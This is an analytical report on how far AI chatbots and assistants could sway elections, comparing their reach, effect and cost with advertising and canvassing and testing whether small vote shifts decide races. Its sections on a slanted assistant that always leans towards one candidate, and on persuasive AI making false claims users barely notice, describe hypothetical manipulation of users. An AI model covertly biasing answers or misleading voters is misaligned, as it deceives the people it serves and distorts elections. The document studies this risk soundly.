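AI's advantage over people is small by this standard. In typed conversations, AI moved opinion about 1.9 times as far as professional canvassers did, so canvassers who reached twice as many people would have had slightly more effect in total. However, a campaign can't freely choose how many people it reaches. It may find it easier to double a message's effect than to multiply its audience by a hundred, even if audience sizes vary more than effects do.

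### Multiplying reach by effect

The total effect of any kind of persuasion on an election is:

Change in vote share = share of voters reached × effect per person reached × share of the effect left on election day

The table applies this to Ortiz's race, using measured figures where they exist.

| Method | Voters reached | Effect per person reached (percentage points) | Effect left on election day | Change in vote share (percentage points) |
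|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online advertisement | 30% | 0.7 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Campaign chatbot | 0.9% | 1.3 | 50% | 0.006 |
| Slanted assistant, election questions only | 8% | 1.3 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Slanted assistant, all users | 50% | 0.7 | 100% | 0.35 |

The advertisement's effect is the average from the 2016 survey experiments, and the chatbot's is the effect of one chat in the 2024 presidential race. The chatbot's reach comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025). They advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw their advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

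The campaign chatbot would need to shift the people it reached by about 23 percentage points to match the advertisement. Even if it worked as well as the chatbots in Canada and Poland, it would gain Ortiz only 0.02 points.

The figures for assistants are more speculative. The third row assumes that everyone who asks about the election has a conversation as persuasive as those in the 2024 experiment. The last row assumes that one assistant serves half of all voters, always leans towards Ortiz, and moves each user no more than a single advertisement would. The effect doesn't fade before election day because people are still using the assistant. If the true effect on each user were 0.1 points, Ortiz would gain only 0.05 points.

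### The price of a conversation

Before estimating costs, Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that unauthorised immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three policies, and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot persuaded more people.

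Outside an experiment, a campaign has to pay for people's attention, so Chen and colleagues compared the cost of showing an unskippable YouTube advertisement with the cost of recruiting people to chat.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat, recruited by advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
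| Chat, recruited by advertisement and $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat, recruited from a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises the journal version, which gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75.

The chatbot appears cheaper per persuaded voter only because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep its full effect outside a survey, where people pay less attention, while the video advertisement would keep 1 percent. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would survive, and used the lowest answer rather than the median, which was 14 percent. A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view of the advertisement, but their assumptions let the chatbot keep 100 times as much of its effect. If the advertisement kept 14 percent, it would cost about $7 per persuaded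 voter.

Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate for presidential television advertising gives the harsh 1 percent figure some support, since it put the cost even higher, at about $170 per affected voting decision. But votes cost so much partly because a new opinion on one policy seldom changes a vote, and a chatbot would face the same problem. The "persuaded voters" in the table changed their minds about a policy, not a candidate. In the 2024 presidential race, the immediate effect of a chat was 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, conversations would cost $184 to $283 per vote, even if none of the effect faded.

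More persuasive models would help somewhat. In a later test, Chen and colleagues found that a chat with newer models had about 1.5 times the effect of a human advocate's video on immigration and 2.3 times on the minimum wage, although the second figure relies on an earlier study's estimate of the video's effect. Those gains are small compared with the difference in cost per contact.

### Who agrees to talk

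The cost also depends on who accepts the invitation. People on survey panels are used to completing tasks for money. Chen and colleagues found signs in the transcripts that these people were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited on Meta's platforms. In the trial that paid people $1, 102 people sent at least one message, but only 73 sent a second. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $73.

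A campaign's invitation might also attract mostly its own supporters. Suppose half of the people in an experiment already agreed with the chatbot, and it raised support by 5 points. That is a persuasion rate of 10 percent among those who didn't already agree. If 80 percent of the people who accept Ortiz's invitation already support her, the same persuasion rate gives a gain of only 2 points, and the cost per persuaded voter rises from $74 to $184.

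Chen and colleagues conclude that advertising is still much easier to expand than AI conversations. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade an estimated 21,000. The survey panel has only about 110,000 active American users, so AI conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters, although a campaign would probably get fewer replies than a university did.

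These numbers support the conclusion less clearly than they seem to. The average effect was 0.05 percentage points per person who saw the YouTube advertisement and 0.044 per person who saw the invitation to chat. These effects are almost equal because the researchers discounted the advertisement's effect so heavily. If the advertisement kept 14 percent of its effect, it would persuade 294,000 of the same 42 million viewers, and advertising would have a clear advantage.

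### Why sceptics expect small effects

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the main obstacle to mass persuasion is the cost of reaching people, which AI does little to reduce. They noted that people's attention is limited and that anyone looking for misinformation can already find plenty. Many predictions about AI and elections had assumed that cheap content would lead to mass persuasion.

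AEI, an American think tank, argues that cheap chatbots could help poorer campaigns compete with richer ones. But in Chen and colleagues' unpaid trial, the AI accounted for only 5 cents of the $3.68 cost per conversation, so free AI would have lowered the cost by just over 1 percent.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that politicians' willingness to lie and break other norms mattered much more than AI in the elections of 2023 and 2024. They point out that voters already have plenty of other things to read and watch, that AI has added little to microtargeting, and that long-standing loyalties and social circumstances shape votes more than any single message. They draw a parallel with commercial advertising, where a 1 percent increase in advertising spending typically raises a company's sales by only about 0.1 percent.

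In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez predict that most people will keep following little political news even if they use AI widely, and that AI will mostly reinforce what people already read and do. Someone who has never looked up a candidate's voting record is unlikely to start just because a chatbot could explain it.

This argument is strong for advertisements, fake videos and other content that competes for attention, but weaker for assistants, because a person who asks one about a candidate is already paying attention. The 2024 elections are also weak evidence about assistants, because fewer people used them then. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative".

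### The audience assistants already have

More than a billion people now use AI, so whoever controls a popular assistant doesn't have to recruit an audience. In the United States, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). About a quarter use them daily, including 4 percent who use them almost constantly (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI*, 2026).

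Few people use AI chatbots for politics. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Those who used chatbots this way most often wanted to know candidates' positions or check facts. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* describes an earlier survey in which 9 percent got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75 percent never did.

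These figures support Nyhan and colleagues' prediction, but 8 percent of American adults is about 21 million people. That is almost 20 times the number of conversations Chen and colleagues estimated a campaign could get by advertising its chatbot to half the country.

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May survey in which 15 percent of registered voters planned to ask chatbots for political information. The share who get such information from AI is probably higher, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and caucusai expected many more voters to come across these while searching.

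The people who ask may also be unusually easy to influence. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used AI to research their ballots and choose candidates. A full American ballot includes offices such as state treasurer, where advertising has much larger effects than in presidential races. An assistant's answer could also have more influence in those races, particularly if the voter reads nothing else about them.

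### Can ordinary answers change opinions?

An AI assistant can influence opinion without being told to persuade anyone. It could favour one side through the facts it mentions first or the objections it leaves out, much as Fox News and CNN do. In controlled experiments, people's stated views have shifted after they used language models that expressed opinions.

Several biased answers from an AI could influence a voter more than one would. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang showed biased content to 1,488 undecided American voters on simulated versions of Google search, X and the voice assistant Alexa. They report that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. But they chose undecided voters and controlled what they saw. Outside the experiment, users have usually made up their minds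 and hear from other sources, so the effect on them would probably be smaller.

The most realistic test is Velez and colleagues' eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Their estimate for a hypothetical vote on a basic income is compatible with both the 0.7-point effect assumed in the table and no effect. Persuasion would probably change votes for a well-known presidential candidate less than votes on a policy.

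### What developers promise

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets out the company's rules for Claude before the midterms. Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and its standing instructions for Claude in the chat app repeat the requirement to stay neutral. Before releasing a model, the company tests it with prompts from across the political spectrum. For example, a model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other would score badly. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95 and 96 percent.

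Anthropic also bans deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics, and misleading information about how to vote. It tested the two models with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, and they responded appropriately at least 99.8 percent of the time. In longer simulated influence operations, such as campaigns with fake personas, Opus responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 90 percent. The legitimate requests included writing campaign material, so the rules still allow a candidate to use Claude for ordinary persuasion.

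According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now gives users information about voter registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles it with state and local election officials.

Anthropic has published its test for even-handedness, and its scores are more credible because others can repeat the test. But the test measures the model's answers, not their effect on users. Two answers of equal length and quality could still move people in one direction if one side's argument is new to them and the other's is familiar. To check for this, a developer could randomly assign people to research an election with or without its assistant and compare how the two groups plan to vote.

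### Renting AI and controlling an assistant

A campaign that pays to use an AI model still has to find an audience, and its opponent can use the same model. If both do, their effects may largely cancel out. A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience, and its rivals can't add their arguments to the assistant's answers. Users also have less reason to be suspicious of those answers, because they asked the questions themselves and see no candidate's name on the reply.

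Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of the AI assistants people rely on for political advice could quickly run a large persuasion campaign. The closest precedent is Russia's one-sided television coverage in 1999.

Competition limits how much one AI company can sway voters. Its users also hear from friends, news outlets and other assistants, and outsiders can test its answers for bias. A company caught favouring a party could lose customers and face government action once the other party took office. But a slight bias might go unnoticed, and might be unintentional.

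Competition offers less protection against a government that can pressure every developer at once. In July 2025, President Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). The order covers only what the government buys, but a developer that wants federal contracts may find it simplest to change its model for everyone. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that AI companies were also defending themselves against accusations of anti-conservative bias as the midterms approached.

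A state that controls AI development directly could go much further. Nyhan and colleagues doubt that AI will change many minds in general, but they think state control is one of the areas where its political effects could be greatest, because the government's preferred account of events could become part of the models themselves.

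## Do audiences learn to resist persuasion?

People often trust a message less once they realise that someone is trying to influence them, but the message can usually still persuade them. In the most direct test, telling readers that an AI wrote an argument did not clearly weaken its effect. People who talk with persuasive AI also barely notice its false claims. Researchers have not yet properly tested whether people become harder to persuade after many conversations with AI.

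### What people know about persuaders

In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. In an abstract reprinted in Oxford University Press' *Research Insights 10.1 The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, they wrote that earlier theories had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In their model, people learn about these goals and tactics over their lives and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them.

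Suppose a neighbour praises Ortiz's new clinic to a voter, who then learns that Ortiz's campaign pays the neighbour. The voter now sees the friendly remark as a sales pitch. Friestad and Wright called this a change in meaning. Such a change doesn't always hurt the persuader. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, found that thinking about persuasion can make people judge a seller more favourably if the seller's tactic is credible.

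Much of the research concerns hidden advertising, such as a blogger praising a product for payment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers on notices that reveal the sponsor. Disclosure lowered people's opinion of the brand and the source, and increased their resistance. Merely recognising the content as advertising helped people remember the brand but did not change their opinion of it. Opinions depended on whether people understood that the content was meant to influence them. A broader meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), reports that persuasion knowledge usually leads to less favourable evaluations, but that results vary considerably.

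Most campaign contact is not hidden in this way. A voter who opens the door to one of Ortiz's canvassers already knows what the canvasser wants, so the small effects in field experiments are probably what remains after voters discount the message.

### A rational audience that knows the persuader's strategy

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how far a persuader can move a perfectly rational audience that knows what the persuader is doing. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, so the judge's prior, the probability of guilt she assigns before seeing evidence, is 0.3. She convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but he must report the results fully and honestly, and the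 judge knows how he designed the investigation.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would convict the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with a less accurate one, which incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

- All 30 guilty defendants look guilty.
- 30 of the 70 innocent defendants also look guilty.
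- The other 40 innocent defendants are in the clear.

Of every 100 defendants, 60 look guilty and half of those are, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. She does so even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

The prosecutor can't do better, because under Bayes' rule the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her prior:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

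Evidence that makes a judge more confident of guilt in some cases has to make her less confident in others, because her average belief must equal her prior, which is 0.3 here. If she convicts a share c of defendants, and each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, then 0.5 × c cannot exceed 0.3, so c cannot exceed 0.6. In general, the highest possible chance of persuading someone to act is the prior divided by the belief needed for action.

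Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Ortiz is the better candidate, and would vote for her if that chance reached 50 percent. A persuader who controlled all the voter's information would have at most a 60 percent chance of winning that vote. For a voter who started at 5 percent, the limit would be 10 percent. No amount of intelligence would let the persuader exceed these limits. But the persuader could still often win over people who are only mildly opposed, even if they understood the persuader perfectly.

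The model also implies that such an audience moves towards the truth on average, whoever is speaking. In the example, the judge's average belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for guilty defendants and falls to about 0.21 for innocent ones. Real people don't always behave like this. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, AI that was free to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. An audience that fully understood both persuaders could not have moved in both directions on average, because the side the AI took had no bearing on whether the theories were true.

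Real voters differ from the judge in several ways. They start with different beliefs from one another and from the persuader. They don't know which facts a chatbot found but left out, and the chatbot may make false claims, which the persuader in the model cannot do. Voters may also count arguments instead of weighing them by Bayes' rule. Experience could teach them to allow for one-sided evidence, but it might not help them spot false claims.

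### When a canvass backfires

Persuasion attempts can backfire. *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) analysed the 2008 Wisconsin experiment that supplied one of the negative estimates in Kalla and Broockman's pool. A liberal organisation randomly assigned 56,000 voters it considered persuadable to receive canvassing, phone calls, mail, some combination, or nothing. Canvassers criticised John McCain's economic record and praised Obama's plans, unless the voter already strongly supported either candidate. A polling firm then phoned all of the voters and recorded the preferences of 12,442.

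Some voters seem to have become less willing to talk about politics at all. Among people who had not voted in any of the previous nine elections, those assigned to be canvassed were 3.9 percentage points less likely to complete the survey, although the survey had no obvious connection with the visit. Among people who had voted in four of the nine, those assigned to be canvassed were 2.9 points more likely to complete it.

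Such changes can make an effect appear where there is none. Among survey respondents, canvassing appeared to raise turnout by 1.5 percentage points, but official records for all 56,000 people showed no significant difference.

Bailey and his colleagues therefore estimated the effect on support for Obama in eight ways, each with different assumptions about the people who didn't answer. The estimates ranged from −1.6 to −1.9 percentage points. Five of the eight confidence intervals excluded zero, and none included a gain of more than half a point. Among people who had voted in at most two of the nine elections, the estimate was −3.7 points (interval −5.2 to −1.3). The Monkey Cage's *Did a Pro-Obama Canvass Produce McCain Supporters?* (2013) points out that the people the campaign put off were the least likely to vote, so it probably lost fewer votes than these figures suggest.

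This is fairly good evidence that the canvass didn't help Obama, but weaker evidence that it hurt him. When the effects in dozens of experiments average close to zero, a few will look like backlash by chance. The reason for any backlash is also unclear. Discounting a canvasser's arguments would only reduce their effect to zero, so voters must have reacted against something else, such as the pressure or the interruption. Each voter in the experiment was the only one registered at their address, and people in larger households might have reacted differently.

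Evidence that tactics become less effective as they become common is mostly indirect. Canvassing appeared to work in France in 2012, where it was new, but not in the United States, where voters were used to it. In Hewitt and colleagues' data, the average effect of an advertisement in races below the presidency roughly halved between 2018 and 2020. Voters may have grown tired of such advertisements, but the candidates were also different, and 2020 was a presidential year.

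### Does an AI label weaken a message?

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people that AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive, as it should if they distrust AI. Each of the 1,601 Americans in the study read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

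The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.7 scale points. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points (interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it could have weakened the messages by nearly a fifth but did not cancel most of their effect. The effect was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (interval −2.9 to 0.8), a difference that could be due to chance. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

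Of the readers who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, so they had not simply ignored the labels. But only 39 percent of readers who saw no label assumed that a human had written the message, so comparing the labeled groups with them understates how much authorship might matter. The word "expert" may also have made the AI sound more trustworthy than a plain label would. The data come from 2024, so attitudes may have changed.

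Other studies have found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. These results don't necessarily contradict Gallegos and colleagues, who point out that people's ratings of a political message poorly predict whether it changes their minds.

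AI labels seem to work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the claim implied by an AI-generated image, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because a photograph counts as evidence only if a camera took it, whereas the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

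Results for conversations are mixed. Gallegos and colleagues cite research in which AI was about equally persuasive under different labels. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of 554 people in which talking with a language model reduced belief in Covid conspiracy theories more when participants thought it was human.

An AI label also doesn't tell people what the sponsor wants, which was the information that mattered most in the research on hidden advertising. A better test of persuasion knowledge would tell people that Ortiz's campaign had paid for the chatbot to win their votes. Even that might not protect them, since Velez and colleagues' chatbot had a large effect despite being openly persuasive.

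### Spotting false claims and preparing for them

People could also resist persuasion by rejecting false claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were barely more suspicious of persuaders who made more of them. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. People who don't notice that a persuader has misled them have no reason to be more careful next time.

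Inoculation, or prebunking, is meant to solve this by warning people in advance, showing them a weakened form of a false claim together with a rebuttal. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested AI-written rebuttals on 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 election. Participants read an article written by GPT-4o or talked with a chatbot that used the same model. The rebuttals addressed rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls, while a control group received material on other election topics. Everyone then read real articles promoting the rumours.

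Belief in the rumours was slightly lower in the inoculated group than in the control group, by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10 at first and by 0.20 points after the election. Confidence in the national election initially rose by 0.16 points, but the later difference could have been due to chance. The articles worked about as well as the chatbot, although the experiment could have missed a small difference between them.

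Inoculation also reduced belief in rumours that the rebuttals had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance. But participants had not read articles promoting those other rumours immediately beforehand, so the result shows that the rebuttals lowered belief generally, not that they helped people resist new persuasion. Separating the two effects would require groups that received the rebuttal without the rumour articles.

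### Who adapts faster?

One forecast is that people will get used to persuasive AI and learn to discount it, until its effects are as small as those of canvassing. Claude became less influential over successive quiz questions, which hints at this. The opposite forecast is that AI will adapt faster than its audience. Developers can train a model on tens of thousands of conversations to find out which replies persuade people, while voters seldom discover that an argument misled them.

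How quickly persuasion loses its effect depends partly on whether people learn to distrust a tactic or a speaker. Suppose a first conversation with an AI moves opinion by 10 scale points, and each further conversation using the same tactic has 80 percent of the effect of the one before. The tenth would move opinion by only 1.3 points. Switching to a new tactic after every three conversations could keep the effect between 6.4 and 10 points if people were learning to recognise the tactic, but it would not help if they were learning to distrust the AI itself.

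Voters therefore seem more likely to grow more resistant to a campaign's chatbot, which they already have reason to distrust, than to a general assistant with a long record of useful answers.

Readers might still be harder to persuade if they stopped after the first few sentences, because AI's lead over expert persuaders seems to come from writing more. But general distrust can also make people doubt accurate information. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, people doubt headlines with an AI label even when they are true or a human wrote them.

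Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations sustain or increase AI's persuasive effects. Many of their participants came back for several sessions but chose how often to return, so comparing early and late sessions would not separate learning from differences between the people who stayed and those who left.

A better experiment would randomly assign some people to nine persuasive conversations with AI and others to nine neutral ones. In a tenth conversation, half of each group would talk to a persuasive AI and half to a neutral one. This conversation would be about a new issue, because otherwise a smaller effect might only mean that the AI had run out of fresh arguments. Further groups could have their tenth conversation with an AI that uses a new tactic or with a human persuader.

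| Persuader in the tenth conversation | If people learn to resist the tactic | If people learn to distrust AI | If people learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same AI, same tactic | Smaller effect | Smaller effect | Same effect as in a first conversation |
| Same AI, new tactic | Same effect | Smaller effect | Same effect |
| Human with a different tactic | Same effect | Same effect | Same effect |

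Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people per label to detect a three-point difference. Comparing two effects, each measured against its own control group, doubles the variance. The basic experiment would therefore need about 1,000 people in each of its four groups, and all 4,000 would have to complete ten conversations.

Many participants would probably drop out, and the people who had grown most suspicious might be the first to leave. Those who remained would then look as easy to persuade as ever. The researchers would also have to survey the people who left, and count refusing to talk to the AI as resistance.

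## When does a shift of less than one point decide an election?

A shift of less than one percentage point of vote share would have changed the winner of four of the seven US presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. Small effects can therefore decide close elections. But a shift of that size would not decide most elections, and it is far too small to change what most of the public wants.

### Conversions and margins

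Suppose Ortiz loses by 50,400 votes to 49,600, a margin of 800 votes, or 0.8 percentage points. Converting one of her opponent's voters moves the margin by two votes, and turning out an extra supporter moves it by one, so she would need 401 conversions or 801 extra supporters to win. In general, she wins if twice the number of conversions plus the number of extra supporters exceeds the margin in votes.

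For the same reason, a shift of d percentage points changes the margin by 2d. If every contest shifts by d towards one party, that party gains all the contests it had lost by less than 2d. Persuasion varies from place to place, but assuming a uniform shift makes elections easier to compare.

One voter can decide the closest elections. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) reports that four candidates for the New Hampshire House of Representatives won by one vote in November 2026. One voter switching from the winner to the losing candidate would have reversed each result, while one additional vote for the losing candidate would only have produced a tie.

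### Close national votes

A few states can decide an American presidential election, because almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 2,912,790 votes to 2,912,253 (the Federal Election Commission's *Federal Elections 2000*). The margin of 537 votes was so small that the layout of the ballots, the weather or one more day of canvassing could each have decided the result, so it can't be attributed to a single cause.

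The table shows which states the loser would have needed in the four closest recent elections.

| Election | States needed | Winner's margin (votes) | Fewest conversions needed | Uniform shift needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Florida | 537 | 269 | 0.005 |
| 2016 | Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 10,704; 22,748; 44,292 | 38,900 | 0.38 |
| 2020 | Arizona, Georgia, Wisconsin | 10,457; 11,779; 20,682 | 21,500 | 0.31 |
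| 2024 | Wisconsin, Michigan, Pennsylvania | 29,397; 80,103; 120,266 | 114,900 | 0.85 |

In 2020, winning the three states would have given Donald Trump only a 269–269 tie in the Electoral College. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with one vote per state delegation, and Trump would probably have won because Republicans controlled more delegations. To win outright, he needed one more electoral vote. Under a uniform shift, the next state to flip would have been Pennsylvania, which Joe Biden carried by 80,555 votes according to HuffPost's *Presidential Election*. Flipping Pennsylvania would have taken a shift of 0.58 points. In 2024, the three northern states would have given Kamala Harris exactly the 270 electoral votes she needed (Fortune, 2024).

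The earlier rough estimate was that a popular AI assistant would gain a candidate 0.35 points by always favouring them. That would have been enough to reverse the 2000 election and produce the tie in 2020, but not quite enough to change the result in 2016.

In October 2016, Colombians rejected a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas by about 54,000 votes out of 12.8 million, so it would have passed with a shift of just over 0.2 points. In Poland's 2025 presidential runoff, Karol Nawrocki beat Rafał Trzaskowski by 50.89 percent to 49.11, and a shift of 0.9 points would have reversed the result. In the AI experiment during that election, one chat raised Trzaskowski's share of stated runoff votes by roughly 5.7 points. If that effect had lasted and Nawrocki's side had done nothing similar, chats with about 16 percent of voters would have been enough to elect Trzaskowski.

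### How many seats would a small shift change?

The table uses the larger set of margins from US House elections to show how many seats each party would have gained from a uniform shift towards it. The margins come from Ballotpedia's *U.S. House margins of victory, 2024* and unofficial results for 2026, excluding two Louisiana seats that were awaiting runoffs in early December 2026.

| Election | Uniform shift (percentage points) | Democratic gain if the shift favours Democrats | Republican gain if the shift favours Republicans |
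|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 1.0 | 6 | 5 |
| 2026 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2026 | 0.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 2026 | 1.0 | 18 | 9 |

A one-point shift could have changed the result in 11 of about 435 House races in 2024 and 27 in 2026, counting shifts in either direction.

A small shift would have changed fewer seats in 2024 than in 2026, but it would have mattered much more for control of the House. Republicans won 220 seats to 215 in 2024, so three more seats would have given Democrats a majority. Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election* adds up the margins in the three closest Republican wins, which total 0.005 percent of all votes for House candidates that year. The widest of the three was 1.01 points, in Pennsylvania's 7th district. A uniform shift of 0.5 points toward Democrats would have left Republicans in control, 218 seats to 217, while a shift of 0.51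 points would have given Democrats the House.

In 2026, Democrats won about 260 seats. Republicans would have needed a uniform shift of nearly five points to deny them a majority.

Scott Colom, a Democrat, won Mississippi's Senate seat by 5,611 votes, or 0.58 percentage points, in the count of 12 November (Higham 2026, *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*). A shift of 0.3 points would have kept the seat Republican. But Democrats had gained eight seats and would have controlled the Senate without Mississippi.

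Small shifts are easier to achieve in races for less prominent offices. The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary* lists the race for Iowa attorney general, which the Democratic challenger won by 1.77 points, so the incumbent needed a shift of about 0.9 points. In earlier races for attorney general, candidates gained 0.19 to 0.26 points for every 100 extra broadcasts of their television ads. An additional advantage of roughly 350 to 450 broadcasts might therefore have won her the race. No realistic amount of advertising would gain a presidential candidate 0.9 points.

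### What it would take to reverse Wisconsin

Trump beat Harris in Wisconsin in 2024 by 1,697,626 votes to 1,668,229, according to akashic.app, which publishes data from MIT's election laboratory. Harris would have won the state if 14,699 Trump voters had switched to her.

Suppose her campaign had paid for one million extra doorstep conversations at $20 each. If four in ten people answer the door, canvassers would have had to try to reach 2.5 million voters, equal to nearly three-quarters of the turnout. The table uses Kalla and Broockman's pooled estimate for personal contact.

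| Assumed effect per conversation (percentage points) | Votes converted | Change in Harris's margin | Cost per converted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66 (upper end of the interval) | 16,600 | +33,200 | $1,200 |
| 0.58 (pooled estimate) | 5,800 | +11,600 | $3,400 |
| 0.1 (estimate without the flyers) | 1,000 | +2,000 | $20,000 |
| −0.50 (lower end of the interval) | −5,000 | −10,000 | None, because the campaign loses votes |

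Harris would have won Wisconsin only if each conversation gained at least 1.47 points. If a bell curve around the pooled estimate describes the possible effects, there is about a 5 percent chance of that and about a 15 percent chance that the conversations would have lost her votes. Without the flyers, the first chance falls to about 1 percent and the second rises to more than 40 percent. A campaign that spends $20 million on this plan is therefore more likely to lose votes than to win the state, and Wisconsin alone would not have made Harris president.

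Television looks much cheaper. At Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate of $170 per affected vote, reversing the result in Wisconsin would cost $2.5 million if all those votes were conversions and $5 million if they all came from turnout. Presidential campaigns spend far more than this in a battleground state. One reason the loser doesn't simply close the gap with more advertising is that the winner can buy more too.

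An AI system would have difficulty reaching enough voters. At 1.3 points per chat, Harris would have needed about 1.1 million chats in Wisconsin alone. Chen and colleagues expected about that many chats from advertising a chatbot to half of all American adults.

### Why a small advantage is hard to use

A campaign can save a lot of money by working only where the result will be close, but it has to choose those places in advance. Of the 11 House seats with margins below two points in 2024, only Maine's 2nd district was that close again in 2026. Republican Brad Finstad won Minnesota's 1st district by 17 points in 2024, but two years later he trailed by 324 votes and asked for a recount (Skinner, 2026, in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). In North Carolina's 5th district, Republicans won by 19 points in 2024 and narrowly lost in 2026.

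Campaigns use polls as well as the last result, but a poll can easily miss by several points, much more than the shift campaigns are trying to produce. According to Inside Elections, some of the closest House races in earlier years attracted little attention from the national parties. Presidential campaigns can choose their targets more reliably. Wisconsin's margin was below one point in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and both parties knew each time that it would probably be close.

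When both parties know where to compete, each can respond to the other's gains. If Ortiz gains half a point from better advertisements and her opponent copies the method, the margin returns to where it started. An advantage lasts longer if the other side doesn't know about it or can't afford to match it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that testing advertisements makes money more important in elections, because a campaign needs a large budget to benefit much from finding a better advertisement. Such testing is already common. The company that supplied their data worked for Democratic candidates in 20 of the 36 House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups before the 2022 election.

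The next election can also undo a narrow win. Higham describes New Hampshire's 1974 Senate race, in which a recount gave the Republican Louis Wyman a lead of two votes. After a long dispute, the state voted again, and the Democrat John Durkin won by 27,000 votes. In Colombia, Congress approved a revised peace agreement less than two months after voters narrowly rejected the original, without holding a second referendum.

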